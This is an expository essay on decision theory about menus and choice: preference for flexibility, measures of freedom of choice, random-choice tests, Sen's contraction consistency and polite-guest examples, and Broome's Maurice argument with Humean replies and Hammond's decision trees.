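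*Scrutiny and Conservatism* (2026) extends the additive representation to menus of acts and allows the weights on possible beliefs to be negative too. A menu with one act leaves no choice, so its value depends only on the weighted average of the beliefs. Negative weights can make this average assign a negative number to some state. The agent would then rather commit to an act that yields less in that state and the same in every other state. The paper therefore requires the average to be an ordinary probability distribution in an additive expected-utility representation, even if some of the weights are negative.

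## Options valued for their own sake

Most of the agents discussed so far want a longer menu because they may later choose something that a shorter menu lacks. The steak-eater who likes to have a choice is certain she will order steak, but she values the menu more than the steak alone, so options have intrinsic value for her. Economists and philosophers who write about freedom of choice have tried to measure this value, and they disagree about whether it depends on anyone's preferences.

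### Counting the options

The simplest measure of how much choice a menu gives is the number of items on it. Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, derived this measure from three axioms:

- *Indifference between no-choice situations.* Any two one-item menus are equally good.
- *Strict monotonicity.* Two different items are better than one of them alone, so {x, y} ≻ {x}.
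- *Independence.* If x is on neither A nor B, then A ≽ B exactly when A ∪ {x} ≽ B ∪ {x}. (This has nothing to do with the independence axiom for lotteries.)

A transitive ranking of the menus from a finite set satisfies all three axioms if and only if it ranks menus by how many items they have. Ranking by size clearly satisfies the axioms. For the converse, we first show that menus of the same size are equally good. The first axiom covers menus with one item. Suppose the claim holds for menus with n items, and take two menus A and B with n + 1. If they share an item, removing it from both leaves two menus with n items, which are equally good, so by independence A and B are too. If they share nothing, swapping one item of A for one item of B gives a menu that shares an item with each. This new menu is exactly as good as A and as B, so by transitivity A ∼ B.

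We still have to show that larger menus are better. By strict monotonicity, {x, y} ≻ {x}. Independence implies that adding the same new items to both sides preserves this ranking, so for each n, some menu of n + 1 items is better than some menu of n items. Menus of the same size are equally good, so every menu of n + 1 items is better than every menu of n items.

The proof uses only the fact that the items are different, and critics have objected to this. Amartya Sen argued that we can't judge how much freedom people have without considering what they want. In his view, three options that a person finds dreadful give her less freedom than three that she finds excellent.

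Near-duplicates cause a different problem. Suppose one traveller can go only by train and another only by car. Neither has any choice, so by the first axiom they have equal freedom. If both can now also take another train, identical to the first and leaving at the same time from the next platform, independence implies that two identical trains give as much freedom as a train and a car. Strict monotonicity implies that two identical trains also give more freedom than one. Hardly anyone would accept either conclusion.

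One reply is to count kinds of options instead, so the two trains count once. This ranking violates strict monotonicity and independence but satisfies both of Kreps's axioms. It satisfies them because it can be represented by a sum over the checklist states, with one state for each kind rather than each dish.

In *On the multi-preference approach to evaluating opportunities*, Nehring and Puppe (1999) argue that any ranking of menus by diversity should satisfy ordinal submodularity. A menu already has whatever diversity its subsets have, so an item that adds diversity to the menu must also add diversity to each subset.

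Somebody still has to decide which options are of the same kind. A red car and a blue car are the same to most commuters, but not to a firm that hires out cars for weddings. It is hard to explain why colour matters to the firm and not to the commuters without mentioning what people might want.

### What a reasonable person might want

If only the agent's current preference counts, a menu is worth only as much as its best item, and someone who prefers steak is no freer when the menu adds a second dish. We can avoid this by evaluating menus using several preferences, including some the agent doesn't have. Peter Jones and Robert Sugden did this in 1982, and Nehring and Puppe generalize the approach.

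They compare two menus only if one contains the other, so they can say whether an addition is worth anything but not how it trades off against other additions. On their account, adding items makes a menu strictly better exactly when some possible preference ranks one of the new items above everything already there. Their basic theorem is Kreps's, but they interpret the states differently. A possible preference may be one the agent thinks it might come to have, or one that would be reasonable or legitimate even if the agent is certain never to have it. For example, a woman who is sure she will never leave her church can still value being free to leave, because a reasonable person might want to.

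This answers both objections to counting. No reasonable preference ranks spoiled steak above fresh steak, so adding spoiled steak to a menu with fresh steak gives nobody more freedom. No reasonable preference ranks the second train above the first either, so the second train adds nothing for a traveller who already has the first, but it does add something for one who has only a car. Because the value of an addition depends on what is already on the menu, Nehring and Puppe doubt that axioms like Pattanaik and Xu's independence help much in ranking opportunities. They also reject strict monotonicity as a general principle. If every extra item makes every menu better, then no item ever makes another superfluous, and the agent can't be committed to any preference between two items.

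The states behind a given ranking may be tastes that the agent expects or tastes that it merely considers reasonable. To distinguish the two, Nehring and Puppe propose a condition called closedness under compromise. A set of preferences is closed under compromise if we can choose utility functions for its members so that every weighted average of these functions also represents a member. If it is reasonable to prefer steak to chicken, and also reasonable to prefer chicken to steak, then it ought to be reasonable to like them equally. Expected tastes need not meet this condition, because a diner may be unsure which dish she will prefer but certain that she won't like them equally.

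Nehring and Puppe prove that a menu preference that satisfies Kreps's axioms has a representation closed under compromise if and only if it meets a further condition, the irrelevance of inessential elements. Suppose that removing x from a menu would cost nothing, and that removing y would cost nothing either. The condition says that removing both also costs nothing. (It makes an exception for items that are equally good under every possible preference, since a traveller can spare either of two identical trains but perhaps not both.)

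A diner violates it if she knows that by this evening she will have gone off steak, chicken or tofu, but not which, and that she will be equally happy with the other two. A menu of any two dishes is then as good for her as a menu of all three. Removing only the steak or only the chicken would leave her no worse off, but removing both would, because tofu may be the dish she goes off. Suppose a dish is worth 1 if she still likes it and 0 if not. Averaging the mood in which she dislikes tofu and the mood in which she dislikes chicken makes steak worth 1 and the others ½ each. If this average were among her possible preferences, adding steak to a menu of chicken and tofu would make the menu better for her, but it doesn't.

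Nehring and Puppe say that it is not entirely clear how strong their condition is. One of their examples suggests that it can let us infer a lot about menus of four meals from what we know about menus of three. Let meals be points on a plane, with the amount of steak on one axis and potatoes on the other, and suppose we know that a third meal adds nothing to two others exactly when it lies on the line segment between them. Take a meal x inside the triangle formed by three meals a, b and c. Draw the line from a through x until it meets the opposite side at a meal y. If a and y are on the menu, x adds nothing, and if b and c are on the menu, y adds nothing. So we can remove either x or y from the menu of all five meals without making it worse. The condition lets us remove both, so x adds nothing to a, b and c.

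If sets of reasonable preferences are closed under compromise, a ranking that comes from such a set must satisfy the condition, but a ranking that comes from uncertainty about future tastes may satisfy it too. Nehring and Puppe prove that the condition is also equivalent to having a representation in which the only ties are those that hold in every possible preference. We would use the same kind of representation for a diner who is unsure what she will want but sure that she will have a favourite.

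The two results are compatible because we can choose the utilities. Suppose one mood ranks steak first, tofu second and chicken third, and the other reverses this order. If the utilities of the first, second and third dishes are 10, 8 and 0, tofu is best in the halfway compromise, with 8 against 5 for each of the other dishes, although it wasn't first in either mood. If they are 10, 1 and 0, tofu isn't best in any compromise, and we can add all the compromises to the set of moods without changing which dishes are worth adding to a menu. Nehring and Puppe space the utilities widely in their proof for this reason.

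### A bonus for every option

Now give the steak-eater a precise formula. She has one utility function u, knows that she will have it this evening, and values a menu at

V(A) = max { u(x) : x ∈ A } + k|A|,

where |A| is the number of items on the menu and k is a positive bonus for each of them. Every extra item raises the value by at least k, so she satisfies preference for flexibility. She also satisfies ordinal submodularity, though only trivially. Adding B to A brings no gain only if everything in B is already on A, and then B adds nothing to a larger menu either.

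By Kreps's theorem, some set of possible future tastes must represent her ranking. Suppose steak is worth 7 to her, chicken 6 and tofu 1, and each item brings a bonus of 2. These four states will do:

| | Usual taste | Steak craving | Chicken craving | Tofu craving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steak | 7 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Chicken | 6 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Tofu | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

If we add the best utility a menu offers in each column, we get V(A) exactly. The full menu, for example, is worth 7 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 13, which is 7 plus three bonuses. So when we apply Kreps's theorem, we again credit her with tastes she knows she won't have, and we can't detect the mistake from her ranking of menus.

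The irrelevance of inessential elements doesn't help either. It restricts only agents for whom some items are dispensable, and for her none are.

Menus of lotteries seem more promising, but they don't always help. If she takes the formula literally, she will want a coin toss between steak and chicken added to a menu that already has both, since it is one more option. That violates indifference to randomisation. Her bonus would also jump when a near-duplicate was added, which Puppe's continuity condition forbids. But suppose she instead values a menu at the expected utility of its best lottery plus, for each dish, twice the highest chance of getting it from any lottery on the menu. This agrees with the original formula for menus of sure dishes. It is also a sum of expected utilities over the four states in the table, so it satisfies all the axioms of Dekel and colleagues' additive representation.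 Their theorem then identifies her states uniquely, but three of them are cravings she never has.

### What the agent later takes

The two kinds of diner do differ in what they order. Ahn and Sarver (2013), in *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice*, combine a ranking of menus with a record of how often the agent later chooses each option from each menu. They assume that the ranking has an additive representation with finitely many states and positive weights, as in Dekel and colleagues' work, and that the later choices come from random tastes. On each occasion the agent draws a state with some probability, picks the best lottery on the menu for that state, and breaks ties by a fixed random rule. Each assumption gives its own set of states, and Ahn and Sarver ask when a single set, with the same probabilities and utilities, fits both the ranking and the later choices.

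Two axioms link the data. The first says that if adding an option p to a menu A makes the menu better (A ∪ {p} ≻ A), the agent chooses p from A ∪ {p} with positive probability. Given the other assumptions, this is equivalent to an axiom called consequentialism, which says that two menus are equally good if they lead to the same choices with the same probabilities. Consequentialism implies the first axiom because, if the agent never chooses p from A ∪ {p}, removing p leaves the agent's choices unchanged, so A is just as good as A ∪ {p}.

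Conversely, the second axiom requires an option to add value to a menu if the agent sometimes chooses it, but the axiom has to allow for ties. A traveller may take the second of two identical trains half the time and yet not miss it if it were cancelled. If the second train became slightly worse, she would never take it. Ahn and Sarver therefore apply the requirement only to options that the agent would still sometimes choose after any small enough change to the option and to the rest of the menu.

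They prove that both axioms hold if and only if a single set of states, probabilities and utilities fits both the menu ranking and the later choices. The first axiom ensures that every taste behind the ranking also appears in the choices, and the second ensures that every taste in the choices is also behind the ranking. Together, the ranking and the choices also determine how likely each taste is, which the ranking alone does not, and how much the agent cares in each state, which the choices alone do not.

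To see how this works, take the diner from the beginning who values {steak, chicken} at 9, {steak} at 7 and {chicken} at 6, and suppose that her ranking of menus with lotteries has fixed the relative sizes of these gains. Chicken adds 2 to a menu with only steak, so the probability of the chicken mood, times the amount by which she then prefers chicken, must be 2. Steak adds 3 to a menu with only chicken, so the same product for the steak mood must be 3. Her orders tell us the probabilities, and division gives the rest:

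| How often she orders chicken when both are available | Preference for chicken in the chicken mood | Preference for steak in the steak mood |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 4 | 6 |
| 10% | 20 | 3.3 |
| 1% | 200 | 3.03 |
| Never | No number is large enough | 3 |

The steak-eater who pays for a choice is in the bottom row. She violates the first axiom because adding chicken improves the menu for her even though she never chooses it. This is true even if her ranking follows the counting formula literally, although that ranking isn't continuous, so Ahn and Sarver's theorems don't cover it.

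In practice we see only finitely many dinners. If a diner's moods are independent from one evening to the next and she orders chicken on 1 per cent of evenings, she has about a 5 per cent chance of ordering steak 300 times in a row. We might still doubt that she cares about chicken on those rare evenings some 66 times as much as she cares about steak on ordinary ones. Caring that much about a rarely used option is strange for dinner but normal for fire extinguishers. People keep one for thirty years without using it, and we don't conclude that they value it for the freedom it gives them.

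Even a violation we are sure of doesn't prove that the agent likes having a choice. Ahn and Sarver suggest that someone who valued a choice of salad and steak but always orders steak may have been wrong to expect a taste for salad. They also say that wanting options one never chooses suggests a pure preference for freedom of choice, and they note that the second axiom alone characterises agents whose anticipated tastes include all their actual ones and possibly more. They leave the resulting model to future work. Repeated observation might help distinguish the two explanations, because a diner who has only mispredicted her tastes should stop paying for the salad option once she notices that she never orders it, while one who likes having a choice has no reason to stop.

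The test can also miss a liking for choice. Suppose the diner orders chicken half the time, prefers it by only 2 when she does, and values having a choice at 1. Chicken then adds 0.5 × 2 + 1 = 2 to the menu, as before. She satisfies the first axiom because she sometimes orders chicken. But the joint model has no term for the value of choice, so it implies that she prefers chicken by 4 in that mood instead of 2. Ahn and Sarver's probabilities and utilities are unique only among explanations in which choice has no value of its own.

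The opposite mistake is to overlook a taste. A diner may not care whether tofu is on the menu and yet order it on some evenings, when she likes it best. She satisfies the first axiom and violates the second. Ahn and Sarver prove that, given their assumptions about the two kinds of data, the first axiom holds if and only if every state behind the agent's menu ranking is also behind her choices and she has the relative probabilities of those states right. How often the diner orders tofu shows how likely the overlooked mood is, but not how much she cares about tofu in that mood, because her menu ranking gives tofu no weight. The model covers only tastes she doesn't foresee at all, not a vague sense that she may have missed something. The data are also hard to collect before her ranking changes, because she may start to care whether tofu is on the menu after ordering it once.

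### The value of choosing well

Jones and Sugden thought a choice is significant when a person, choosing reasonably, goes against a preference he might reasonably have had. In 1999, Nehring and Puppe knew of no worked-out theory of such ideas. *A Representation of Preference over Preferences and the Act of Choosing* (Ji, 2024) is a recent attempt at one. It ranks pairs (x, A), where x is the item chosen from the menu A. In this first version, the agent cares only about what someone willingly gives up and for what, and not at all about outcomes.

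The main axiom, Relativity, is that for any two menus, some choice from the first is exactly as good as some choice from the second. (Menus here include all random mixtures of their items.) Ji's idea is that people can choose well from a bad menu and badly from a good one. Suppose one candidate took $10 when the alternative was nothing, and another took $20 when $30 was available. An investor who wants a partner who cares about money will prefer the first candidate. Relativity implies that all choices from one-item menus are equally good, much like Pattanaik and Xu's first axiom.

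Together with assumptions from expected utility theory, Relativity gives

V(x, A) = v(x) − v(r(A)),

where v describes the preference that the agent thinks one ideally ought to have, and r(A) is a reference option from the menu. If the reference is the best option, no choice is ever worth more than 0, and having a choice only creates a chance to go wrong. Ji calls this attitude pure paternalism. Under pure libertarianism, the reference is the worst option, and having a choice never does harm.

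Suppose the steak-eater is a pure libertarian, with v equal to 7 for steak, 6 for chicken and 1 for tofu. Choosing steak over chicken is worth 1 to her, and choosing steak over tofu is worth 6. A choice between identical trains is worth nothing, which is an improvement on counting options. But adding a dreadful option improves the menu, and a worse option improves it more, which Sen would hardly call freedom.

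If she always picks the best item, she values a menu at its highest v minus its lowest. This equals the highest v plus the highest −v, which is a sum over two states, so her ranking of menus again satisfies Kreps's axioms. On his interpretation, she is unsure whether she will have her usual taste tonight or its exact opposite. Her orders would again show that this interpretation is wrong, because she never orders the worst item even though it adds value to the menu.

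Ji recognises that people take little pride in avoiding obviously bad options, such as polluted water. Ji's 2025 version therefore makes the reference depend on a second utility function u, which describes what the person is expected to want. Gul and Pesendorfer's temptation formula gives the reference's value as the highest v + u on the menu minus the highest u. Pride requires u and v to conflict. If they are the same, the reference is the best option, so choosing clean water over polluted water is worth 0.

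In Ji's example, a person divides money between himself and somebody else. He expects to be selfish but would like to be fair. Suppose the fair division has v = 5 and u = 0, and the selfish one has v = 0 and u = 8. The reference is worth 8 − 8 = 0, so choosing the fair division is worth 5. Now suppose a third division, with v = 6 and u = 10, gives both people more than either of the others. Adding it raises the reference to 16 − 10 = 6. Choosing the new division is worth 0, because anyone would choose it, and choosing the fair one is worth −1. Someone who cared only about the act of choosing would therefore prefer not to have the option that is best for everybody. So an agent can care about options for their own sake and still violate preference for flexibility.

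In the latest version, Ji's (2026) *A Representation of Preference over Preferences and Choices*, the evaluator cares about both outcomes and what a choice reveals. The representation identifies these two concerns separately, which a ranking of menus alone couldn't do. For example, a diner might eat steak when nothing else was on offer, or eat steak when chicken was also available. If she wants flexibility only for the sake of her meals, she finds the two equally good, but if she likes to choose, she prefers the second.

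It is hard to offer anyone that comparison, because a diner who books "steak, with chicken on the menu" in advance has committed herself to steak and no longer has the option of chicken. One of the tests in Ji's 2025 version avoids this problem by asking people to judge the choices of others. In this test, one person decides how much of a sum of money to give to another. The recipient first appoints that person from candidates whose earlier choices are on record. She will compare what the candidates took with what they could have taken, so her appointments show how she ranks pairs of items and menus. But she ranks the pairs by what she can infer from them about her own share, and she might do so even if she had no wish to choose anything herself.

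## Menu-dependent choice and what counts as an outcome

Liking to have a choice and choosing differently when the menu changes are separate traits, and an agent can have either without the other. A diner with the first trait values a menu above its best dish, but she may still order steak whatever else is available. A diner with the second switches dishes when the menu changes, even if both dishes were available all along. The two traits are easy to confuse because in both cases the agent seems to care about the menu itself.

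### Choosing from a smaller menu

Let C(A) be the item an agent chooses from menu A, and assume for simplicity that it always chooses exactly one. Contraction consistency, also known as Sen's property alpha, says that an item chosen from a menu is still chosen from any smaller menu that contains it:

if C(A) = x and x ∈ B ⊆ A, then C(B) = x.

Someone who orders steak from a menu of steak, chicken and tofu should still order steak when the kitchen runs out of tofu.

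When the set of items is finite, an agent satisfies contraction consistency exactly when it chooses by one fixed ranking of the items. An agent that always takes the highest-ranked item satisfies the condition. Conversely, if an agent satisfies the condition, we can construct its ranking by listing its choice from the full menu, then its choice from the remaining items, and so on until none remain. For any menu A, let x be the item in A that is highest on this list. Every item in A was still available when the agent chose x, so by contraction consistency it also chooses x from A.

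The steak-eater who gets a bonus k for each option on the menu satisfies the condition. If she chooses x from menu A, she gets u(x) + k|A|. The bonus is the same whether she takes the steak or the chicken, so it cancels when she compares them, and she always takes the dish with the highest u. The same is true for any bonus that depends only on the menu.

The case is different if the bonus also depends on the item. Suppose refusing food means something to a person only when there is a good dinner to refuse. She eats stale bread when it is the only food, but eats nothing when there is also a roast. Adding the roast changes her choice between eating bread and eating nothing.

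The best-known violation comes from Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*. A dinner guest sees one apple left in the fruit basket and politely takes nothing. If there had been two apples, she would have taken one. Let x be taking nothing, y the apple and z a second apple. Then

C({x, y}) = x and C({x, y, z}) = y,

although contraction consistency requires her to choose y from {x, y} too.

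The guest need not value any basket above the best thing in it. Suppose an apple is worth 1 to her and nothing is worth 0, and she knows how she will behave. A basket with two apples is worth 1, as in the standard model. A basket with one apple is worth 0, because she will leave it, so she values it *below* its best item. And if she forgets about her manners when she decides which invitation to accept, she will value every basket at its best item and then leave the last apple anyway. All four combinations are possible:

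| | Chooses by one ranking of the items | Choice changes with the menu |
|---|---|---|
| Values menus at their best item | A diner who cares only about the meal | A polite guest who forgets her manners when accepting invitations |
| Values menus above their best item | A diner who always orders steak but pays for a choice | A polite guest who also enjoys having a lot to choose from |

### Is the polite guest inconsistent?

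R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa had described a similar case in 1957. A customer orders chicken when a restaurant offers only chicken and steak, but orders steak when it also offers frog's legs. He doesn't want frog's legs, but a kitchen that serves them can probably cook a steak well. Suppose a good steak is worth 10 to him, chicken 7 and a bad steak 2. If he thinks the steak has an even chance of being good, it is worth 6, so he orders chicken. If the frog's legs raise that chance to 80 per cent, the steak is worth 8.4, and he orders it.

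The standard view can explain this customer's choices. He has one ranking of outcomes, which distinguishes good steak from bad steak, and the menu gives him information about which he will get. We can test this explanation by telling him beforehand how good the kitchen is. Whether frog's legs are on the menu should then not affect his choice.

The guest learns nothing from the second apple, so we can't explain her choices in this way. Sen argues that they may be perfectly reasonable. In *Is the idea of purely internal consistency of choice bizarre?*, he answers yes, arguing that we can't tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as objectives, values or norms. Unlike two statements, two choices can't contradict each other until we know what the person is trying to achieve. The guest's choices fit her rule of never taking the last piece, but the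 same choices would be inconsistent in someone who wanted as much fruit as possible.

Passing the test doesn't make someone reasonable either. A diner who wants to eat well but always orders the worst dish satisfies contraction consistency, because the worst dish on a menu is still the worst when other dishes are removed. The economist Peter Hammond, in *Rationality in Economics*, likewise says that consistency isn't enough for rationality, since one shouldn't minimise what it is rational to maximise.

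In *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997), Sen describes a guest at a garden party who would be delighted if the host led him to the most comfortable chair, but who won't take it for himself. The chair is the same either way, so he must care about how he comes to sit in it. Sen calls the chair the "culmination outcome", and the chair together with the process that led to it the "comprehensive outcome". People who care about the process can maximise over comprehensive outcomes, even if their choices look erratic to somebody who records only culmination outcomes.

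### Redescribing the last apple

Defenders of the standard model can accept this and say that the guest satisfies contraction consistency after all. Taking the last apple and taking an apple while another remains are different outcomes. If the first is worth 0 to her, the second 2 and taking nothing 1, she chooses the best available outcome from both baskets. The one-apple basket is no longer a smaller version of the two-apple basket, and the outcome she chose from the two-apple basket isn't available from the one-apple basket.

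This reply is convincing in her case, but we can use it to defend any behaviour at all. Let C be any rule for choosing one item from each menu, and let an outcome be a pair (x, A), which means choosing x from menu A. Define

U(x, A) = 1 if x = C(A), and U(x, A) = 0 otherwise.

An agent that faces menu A can reach only the outcomes (x, A) with x in A. Exactly one of these has utility 1, namely the one in which the agent takes C(A). So the agent always chooses the outcome with the highest utility. The proof assumes nothing about C, which could describe a person who throws darts at the menu. (If the agent finds several items on a menu equally acceptable, we give 1 to each of them.)

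With four dishes, there are 20,736 ways to choose one dish from every menu. Only 24 of these satisfy contraction consistency, one for each strict ranking of the dishes. But if each outcome is a dish paired with a menu, all 20,736 maximise some utility function. Because no outcome then appears on more than one menu, choices from some menus can't help us predict choices from others, however many we have seen.

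A less extreme redescription avoids this problem. Suppose a guest always leaves the largest slice of cake and takes the second largest. We can explain her choices by adding one fact to the description of each slice, whether it is the largest available. She would rather not take the largest slice, but otherwise she prefers larger ones. With four slices whose sizes we don't know, this explanation allows only 24 of the 20,736 possible patterns of choice, one for each way of ordering the slices by size. It is just as easy to refute as the claim that she chooses by a fixed ranking. An explanation that describes outcomes more finely can therefore still be tested, unless we may add whatever distinctions the choices require.

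### Broome's argument and Maurice's holidays

John Broome used this threat of emptiness in *Weighing Goods* (1991) to attack a view of rationality that goes back to David Hume. Hume thought a person need not be irrational to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on their finger. A moderate Humean holds that no preference is irrational on its own, but that a set of preferences is irrational if it is inconsistent. An extreme Humean accepts any set of preferences. Broome argues that the moderate view collapses into the extreme one.

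His example is Maurice, who chooses between holidays two at a time. Maurice prefers staying at home to going to Rome, going to Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. These preferences form a cycle. If he had to choose from all three, any choice would violate contraction consistency, because he rejects each option when the only alternative is the one he prefers to it.

Maurice has an explanation. He thinks it would look cowardly to stay at home when he could have gone mountaineering, but not when he could have gone to Rome. Let R be going to Rome and M mountaineering, and write Hᵣ for staying at home when the alternative was Rome and Hₘ for staying at home when the alternative was mountaineering. Then his preferences are

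Hᵣ ≻ R ≻ M ≻ Hₘ,

and there is no cycle. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, compares him with another of Sen's polite guests. This guest's host offers a choice of two desserts and will eat the other one herself. The guest takes a big apple rather than an orange, and an orange rather than a small apple, but politely takes the small apple when the alternative is the big one.

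In Mamou's reconstruction, Broome's argument has seven steps:

1. Rational preferences are transitive.
2. Maurice's preferences seem rational, but they are not transitive.
3. If we split "staying at home" into two outcomes, his preferences become transitive.
4. If we may split outcomes however we like, we can make any preferences transitive, so the requirement of transitivity is empty.
5. To avoid this, rationality must either limit how we split outcomes or require people to be indifferent between some of the outcomes we get by splitting.
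6. A moderate Humean can't accept either restriction.
7. Moderate Humeanism therefore collapses into extreme Humeanism.

The fourth step is the triviality proof applied to pairs. If we label each holiday with the alternative that Maurice gave up, we have six outcomes, and each of his three choices is between two outcomes that occur in neither of the others. Transitivity can rule out a combination of preferences only if the comparisons share an outcome. Maurice could still compare Hᵣ with M, but he can never choose between them, because whenever mountaineering is available, staying at home means turning it down. Transitivity therefore no longer restricts the preferences that people could act on, which Broome calls "practical preferences".

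Broome suggests two ways to restore the restriction. The first counts two outcomes as different if and only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. The second lets us split outcomes freely but requires people to be indifferent between two outcomes if no difference between them could justify a preference.

Maurice's rationality doesn't depend on which approach we use. Suppose that his wish not to look cowardly is no reason to prefer one way of staying at home to the other. Under the rule, Hᵣ and Hₘ are then the same outcome, and his preferences form a cycle again. Under the indifference requirement, the outcomes remain separate, but he must be indifferent between them (Hᵣ ∼ Hₘ), while his preferences imply Hᵣ ≻ Hₘ. If the wish is a good reason, he is rational under either approach. Broome doesn't say whether it is.

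A moderate Humean seems unable to accept either remedy, because both imply that a particular preference, such as one between Hᵣ and Hₘ, can be irrational however well it fits with the person's other preferences. Broome (1993), in *Can a Humean be moderate?*, concludes that the moderate Humean must therefore accept that "rationality does not constrain practical preferences".

Most people would say that the polite guest's choices make sense, but not those of a guest who takes an apple only if there is an odd number of grapes on the table. Yet we can describe both guests as maximising if the outcome includes whether the apple is the last one in the first case, and the number of grapes in the second. To treat the guests differently, we have to say that manners are worth caring about and the parity of grapes is not. Broome is willing to say this, but a Humean would rather find a distinction that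 doesn't depend on what is worth caring about.

### Humean replies

In a 1996 reply to Broome, James Dreier suggests asking Maurice what he cares about. If Maurice prefers mountaineering to staying at home *because* of how the two are related, he should be able to imagine a choice between Hᵣ and M and say that he prefers Hᵣ. If he has never noticed that his preferences form a cycle, or has noticed and doesn't care, he is irrational. Dreier can therefore criticise some people with cyclic preferences without declaring any preference irrational in itself.

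Mamou objects that people whose preferences make sense can fail this test. Mauricette makes the same three choices as Maurice, but for her the outcome that needs splitting is Rome. She loves skiing, so she prefers mountaineering to staying at home, and she loves the city, so she prefers Rome to mountaineering. But she gets homesick in Rome if she knows she could have stayed at home. Her choices are as intelligible as Maurice's, but nothing in this story implies that she prefers Hᵣ to M.

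Alanis is like Mauricette, except that she happens to prefer Hᵣ to M because she is relieved not to be homesick in Rome. She passes the test, but according to Mamou, the preference being tested isn't what justifies her cycle. This second objection is weaker, because Alanis's preferences over the finer outcomes are consistent and the test's only error is to give the wrong explanation of her cycle.

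Dreier could avoid both problems by asking about every comparison of this kind. Mamou thinks this demands too much, since people would have to consider a long list of impossible choices before they could count as rational. The test would also depend on what people say. The triviality proof shows that for any pattern of choices there are *some* preferences over impossible choices that would make it consistent. Dreier asks whether the person really has those preferences, and we can't find that out by watching what she chooses.

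The philosopher Philip Pettit argued in 1991 that people want things for their properties. John may want to go to the cinema tonight because he will enjoy the film, but also be reluctant because going will disappoint his mother. Decision theory starts from his attitude to going and doesn't explain how these properties produce it. Pettit concludes that decision theory needs an outside account of which outcomes are the same, and he looks for it in our everyday understanding of why people do things. Mamou agrees that something is missing but finds the appeal to everyday psychology unsupported.

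Mamou's own reply is to deny the sixth step. A textbook description of a bet on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn presupposes that the agent cares only about the money. If she also liked looking at red balls, the description would have to mention that. In general, when we describe a decision problem, we imply that the description includes everything relevant that the agent cares about. Maurice can say that {R, M, H} is such a description, or that {R, M, Hᵣ, Hₘ} is, but not both. According to decision theory, he is irrational under the first description but not the second, and the theory doesn't determine which description is correct. Mamou argues that moderate Humeanism doesn't determine this either, because it is a view about preferences over outcomes that somebody has already described. On this argument, moderate Humeanism is neutral about whether there are limits on how we split outcomes,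 and Broome was wrong to demand otherwise.

Mamou supports this division of labour with an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. Subjects are told that a disease is expected to kill 600 people. Most prefer a programme that will certainly save 200 of them to one with a one-third chance of saving everybody. But when the same programmes are described in terms of deaths, most prefer the gamble to the certain death of 400 people. Psychologists usually call this inconsistent. According to Mamou, that verdict assumes "200 will be saved" and "400 will die" describe the same outcome for the subjects, which is a claim about what they care about, not a result of decision theory.

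This protects moderate Humeanism as Mamou defines it, but it doesn't answer Broome's question, because someone still has to decide which description of Maurice's holidays is correct. Mamou proposes a separate theory of representation to do this, and admits that an argument like Broome's might succeed there. Either that theory allows everything Maurice says he cares about, in which case he can defend any choices he likes, or it excludes some of the things people claim to care about.

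One might hope to avoid the problem by using Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, in which the desirability of a proposition doesn't depend on how finely we divide it up. Let C now be the proposition that Maurice looks like a coward. The desirability of staying at home, H, is a weighted average:

Des(H) = P(C | H) · Des(H and C) + P(not C | H) · Des(H and not C).

Suppose staying at home is worth 9 to Maurice if he doesn't look like a coward and 2 if he does, while Rome is worth 7 and mountaineering 6. If the two ways of staying at home are equally likely, staying at home is worth 5.5 overall. The resulting ranking of Rome, then mountaineering, then home is transitive, but it implies that he would choose Rome over staying at home. He does the opposite, because when the alternative is Rome he knows that staying at home won't look cowardly, so he values it at 9. Mamou concludes that Jeffrey's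 theory doesn't settle whether Maurice is rational, because we still need to know which proposition he is evaluating when somebody offers him the chance to stay at home.

### Hammond's decision trees

Hammond tries to derive consistency from the idea that only consequences matter. He considers decision trees, which are diagrams of successive decisions with a consequence at the end of each path. In *Rationality in Economics*, Hammond uses three postulates:

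- *Unrestricted domain.* The agent's behaviour is defined for every finite decision tree whose endpoints are consequences from a given set.
- *Dynamic consistency.* At any decision, the agent behaves as it would if the rest of the tree were the whole tree.
- *Consequentialism.* The consequences of the agent's behaviour depend only on which consequences are feasible, and not on the structure of the tree.

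One of his examples is a teenager who thinks it would be best to smoke for a few years and then stop, second best never to start, and worst to smoke for life. If he could decide once and for all, he would smoke and then stop. If he has to decide again later, and doesn't foresee that he will be addicted by then, he will end up smoking for life. The feasible consequences are the same in both decision trees, but he ends up with a different one in each, so he violates consequentialism.

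Together, the three postulates imply contraction consistency. Suppose an agent chooses y from {x, y, z} but x from {x, y}. Now suppose it faces a tree in which it first either takes z or moves on to a choice between x and y. All three consequences are feasible, so by consequentialism the agent must end up with y, which requires moving on and then choosing y. But the rest of the tree, taken on its own, offers only x and y, and there the agent chooses x. By dynamic consistency, it must also choose x at that point in the full tree, which contradicts its choosing y.

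The polite guest is in this position if the host offers her one apple from the kitchen before she sees the basket, which contains one more. If she declines the first apple, the host takes it away, and she must decide whether to take the second. If she refuses it because it is now the last one, she ends up with nothing, although she would have taken an apple if she had seen both together. If she takes it because she has already passed one up, she chooses differently than she would have if the decision tree had started with the basket.

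Hammond would answer by describing the consequences more fully. Hammond (1992), in *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics*, requires a definition of consequences broad enough that the structure of the tree no longer matters, and says that critics have often failed to see how many familiar objections this can meet. Hammond (2022), in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*, includes in the description of a consequence the psychological regret that other economists have modelled. We could do the same for the guest and distinguish "an apple, having passed one up" from "an apple, having had no other".

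The contradiction then disappears, but the proof of contraction consistency no longer works. It needs the same consequences to be available both in the second part of the tree and from a basket that never had another apple. If each consequence records what the agent passed up on the way to it, the two situations have no consequences in common. Consequentialism requires the agent to behave the same way only when the feasible consequences are the same, so it no longer requires the same behavior in both situations.

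A fuller description of consequences also conflicts with the unrestricted domain postulate, which requires a tree in which the guest chooses between taking the last apple and taking an apple while another remains. No host can offer her that choice, just as nobody can offer Maurice a choice between Hᵣ and M. Hammond's proof works if consequences are described narrowly, but the guest can then reject consequentialism because she cares about more than fruit. She can accept consequentialism if the description includes the menu, but then the proof no longer constrains her choices.

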